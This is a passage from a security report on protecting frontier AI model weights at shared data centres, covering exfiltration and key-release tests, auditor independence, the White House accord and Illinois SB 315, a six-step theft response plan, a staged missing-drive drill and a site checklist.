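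A wider scope would still leave gaps in the standards. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so an assessor can follow a standard carefully and never ask how many copies of the model exist. It also found that data centre standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, which are stray equipment signals that an eavesdropper can pick up.

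### Tests that produce evidence

| Test | What the tester does | What to keep as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow | Tries to send a file of random data, as large as the model, through every exit | The speed, the time of the alarm and the amount that got out |
| Key release | Requests a key with an altered program, a withdrawn software version, an unlisted processor, a reused attestation, or two approvers from one company | A refusal and an alarm for each attempt |
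| Access review | Arrives unannounced and compares every working badge and account with the employers' staff lists | The number that should have been closed, and for how long |
| Delivered hardware | Opens new trays and compares parts and firmware with the manufacturer's records | Photographs, serial numbers and firmware fingerprints |
| Joint drill | Stages an incident that involves every party | The time each party took to act |

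The outflow test should include the management network and the repair firm's support line. With a cap of 32 megabits per second, 1% of the example site's model could leave every 83 minutes. If the parties want to lose no more than that, someone has to notice and stop the test file within 83 minutes. The tester should also try sending pieces of the file by different permitted routes. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips cannot prevent an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to get data out.

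For the key test, the developer should use a key that opens only a dummy file. Repeated refusals would show that the key service applies its rules, but not that it could detect a well-forged attestation.

Checking only a sample of badges saves little time, because a computer can compare the whole list in seconds. A sample can also easily miss badges that belong to people who have left. If the example site has five such badges among its 600, a random sample of 60 will miss all five about 59% of the time.

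Hardware takes longer to inspect, so some sampling is unavoidable. Opening 50 trays at random from a delivery of 500 will almost certainly reveal tampering if 50 trays have been altered, but there is only a 10% chance of finding it if just one has. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a batch of counterfeit parts, but not a spy who needs only one server. The site should inspect every tray that will hold weights and can sample the rest.

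Guards need testing too. The SL5 draft includes a government rule that guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is outside locked containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. A hall of servers running the model is closer to the first case.

### Who can audit a shared site

The auditor should be independent of all eight parties, their lenders and the custodian of the logs, and should disclose its own shareholders, because large funds also invest in firms that advise and inspect, as Mubadala did with Socotec. An auditor also should not assess controls it helped design, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her point holds even though her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

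The auditor needs the right to enter the halls, query the management network, inspect firmware, watch key releases, read the relevant contract clauses and interview subcontractors' staff. Few firms have the skills for all of this, so one firm can hire a hardware laboratory and break-in specialists. It should still sign a single report, because three separate reports could easily leave the same gap uncovered. All the parties should pay the fee in advance so that none can withhold it over a bad finding.

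A full audit report would be very useful to a thief. The developer should receive every finding about a route to the weights, directly from the auditor and before the company concerned can edit it. Each of the other parties should get the findings on its own systems. The funds need only the site's overall rating and a list of overdue repairs.

### The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

Two American measures will soon bring outside auditors to AI developers. The first is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no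 legal duties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31.

The second is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that California and New York do not require such audits. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

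| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit | Yearly from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| What the auditor examines | Whether the developer's controls on its models work | Whether the developer follows the law's rules on safety frameworks, including its promises on securing unreleased weights |
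| Independence | Not defined, according to Desai | No financial interest between auditor and developer; the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the developer's board | The developer; the public, a state agency and the attorney general get redacted copies |
| Sites the developer does not own | No mention in Mascellino's summary | No mention in the audit rules, though the auditor must assess who is responsible for making contractors comply |

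The controls that Mascellino describes mainly concern what a model might do, such as helping with a cyberattack or breaking into other companies' systems. Oracle, Crusoe and SB Energy, which run or own sites that OpenAI uses, did not sign the accord. An auditor hired under it could therefore examine OpenAI thoroughly without entering a building that holds its weights.

SB 315 gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but it requires only the developer to provide them, and the developer may not have the operator's camera footage or the repair firm's records. SB 315's independence rule would also allow the auditor to own shares in the operator. The developer can close both gaps by writing the auditor's access and independence into the security agreement that all the parties sign. Illinois lets a developer restrict copying and require the auditor to read sensitive documents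 on its premises, and the other parties could reasonably ask for the same protections.

### The order of response

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that companies write a response plan specifically for the theft of weights. At the example site, the plan could have six steps:

| Step | Who may order it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve all records | Any party | Every party and the log custodian |
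| 2. Stop the outflow | Developer for its own traffic; cloud provider or operator for shared connections | The network's owner |
| 3. Revoke keys | Developer | Developer's key service |
| 4. Isolate people and machines | Any party for people; developer or cloud provider for machines | Operator, guards and cloud provider |
| 5. Notify | Each party for the developer; lawyers for governments and insurers | The same people |
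| 6. Decide on shutdown | Developer for its own servers; developer and cloud provider together for a shared hall | Cloud provider; operator if it has to cut the power |

Responders should preserve records first, because later steps can destroy evidence, but this should take only one message. Nobody should wait for replies before cutting a connection. If data is leaving fast, the site's equipment should cut the connection automatically.

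One person should be able to order any of the first four steps without a second approval. The SL5 draft repeats a warning from NIST that requiring two approvals can be risky when safety depends on an immediate response. Reconnecting a machine, like restoring a badge, should require two companies to agree.

Revoking a key stops the key service from sending it out again, but servers already running the model still have readable weights in memory. Restarting those servers clears the weights and any trace an intruder left in memory, so an investigator may want to copy the memory first. That copy must stay in the weight enclave because it would contain weights.

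The people who would handle a suspected insider work for different companies, so the agreement should list their names and night-time phone numbers.

### When evidence or a shutdown costs somebody money

Suppose the repair firm finds malware on a technician's laptop. The developer needs the laptop immediately, but the firm's lawyer may advise against handing over evidence that could lose the firm a lawsuit. Companies also often have their lawyers commission the investigation so that the report stays confidential.

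The security agreement should require each party to hand over the facts within an hour, whoever is at fault, and state that doing so is not an admission of fault. The parties can keep their lawyers' opinions private. A company that withholds evidence should pay for any shutdown that the delay prolongs. The agreement cannot bind prosecutors or outsiders harmed by the theft, so a party with a lot to hide may still refuse. If it does, the log custodian's copies are the best remaining source of evidence.

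Shutdowns set the developer against companies that do not own the model. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time makes these decisions harder. Suppose the example site has 500 servers with four chips each. At $100,000 per chip over five years, a day's shutdown wastes about $110,000 of the chips' value. If lost sales bring the total to $1 million, and the model is worth $1 billion, the developer should accept a shutdown that reduces the chance of theft by more than:

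$1,000,000 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 0.1 percentage points

The cloud provider would decide differently, because it would lose revenue and has no model to protect. The developer should therefore have the final say over its own servers, and the parties should share the costs as the security agreement provides.

### A drill: the missing drive

At 9 a.m., a repair technician replaces a failed tray at the example site. By 10 a.m., the cloud provider's engineer has sealed the failed tray's two drives in a numbered bag. When two people open the bag at 2 p.m. to shred the drives, they find only one.

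An outside referee has staged the apparent theft with dummy drives, and only one manager at the developer and one at the cloud provider know that it is an exercise. The referee intercepts notices to the authorities and any order that would interrupt customers' service, and gives the responders later findings in writing. Workers whose badges are withdrawn are told immediately that it is an exercise.

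| Hour | What the parties learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One drive is missing | The developer orders everyone to preserve records; guards stop all equipment from leaving |
| ¼ | The drive could hold the whole encrypted model | The cloud provider limits outflow; the developer stops releasing keys to that hall |
| ½ | Four people handled or guarded the drives | The operator suspends the badges of the technician, engineer, custodian and guard; their employers suspend their accounts |
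| 1 | The four work for four different parties | An outside investigator named in the agreement takes over; pairs from different companies search the building |
| 2 | The number on the bag differs from the one in the log | The investigator treats the loss as theft; the developer alerts the authorities chosen beforehand |
| 4 | The guarding firm's lawyer wants to review the video before releasing it | The investigator uses the log custodian's copy |
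| 6 | The failed tray had saved a crash file, with readable weights from its four chips, on the missing drive | The developer assumes it has lost up to 36% of the weights in plaintext |
| 8 | Outgoing traffic looks normal | The developer encrypts its stored copies with a new key and restarts the servers in batches |
| 12 | Nobody has found an intruder on the network | The developer and the cloud provider keep the hall running, but isolate the rack and stop all repairs |
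| 24 | The lawyers have checked which notice deadlines apply | The parties send the first notices |
| 36 | A drive from another tray vanished five weeks ago, with a crash file from four chips that held a different part of the model | The developer raises its estimate to 73% and reconsiders a shutdown |
| 48 | Video shows the same guard alone with both bags | The operator replaces the guards; two companies agree to readmit the other three workers |
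| 72 | Neither drive has turned up | The developer's chief executive signs a statement of what to assume lost; each party gets a list of repairs with dates |

The most damaging delay came before hour 0, when the drive was out of the investigators' reach for up to four hours, long enough to get it to an airport. Shredding the drives before anyone leaves the hall would remove most of that delay, and turning off crash files would keep plaintext off the drives. If the site had overwritten its video after 30 days, nobody could have connected the guard to the earlier theft.

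The referee should record how long each party took and, within a few weeks, repeat the steps that failed. Later drills should begin differently, perhaps with an unexplained key release or with police at the door demanding entry. Outside the developer's country, choosing whom to alert at hour 2 is delicate, because calling the local police may bring the host government into the server hall.

### What nobody can undo

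A new key protects only future copies, not one that somebody has already taken in plaintext, such as the crash files in the drill.

If the thief has only an encrypted copy, the developer can still make it useless by re-encrypting its own copies with a new key and then destroying every copy of the old key, including backups and the shares of a split key. This works only if the thief never obtained the old key, so the developer should check the key-release log on the first day and treat the stolen copy as readable if the log leaves any doubt.

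If the weights were stolen in plaintext, the developer can only limit the harm. It can warn its government and the companies most at risk. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find as many as possible and report them for repair before the thief exploits them.

### A checklist for judging a site

For each question, accept only evidence less than a year old, and count a missing answer as a failure.

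| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Do the parties know who can reach the weights? | The access map, with a dated contract clause or account list for each entry |
| How secure is the weakest party with a route to them? | Its rating, and the tests behind the rating |
| Would anyone notice the model leaving? | Outflow test results for every exit |
| Does the key service refuse bad requests? | A log of test requests, refusals and alarms |
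| Do people lose access when they leave? | The result of the last unannounced review |
| Can the site account for every drive? | Serial numbers of drives received, in use and destroyed, with matching totals |
| Can one company alter the records unnoticed? | The result of an attempt to change an old log entry |
| Can the developer stop a theft without asking permission? | The signed clause, and the time it took in the last drill |
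| Was the auditor independent, and what did it not examine? | Its owners and clients, and a list of exclusions |
| Have the parties fixed the faults they found? | The results of a second test |
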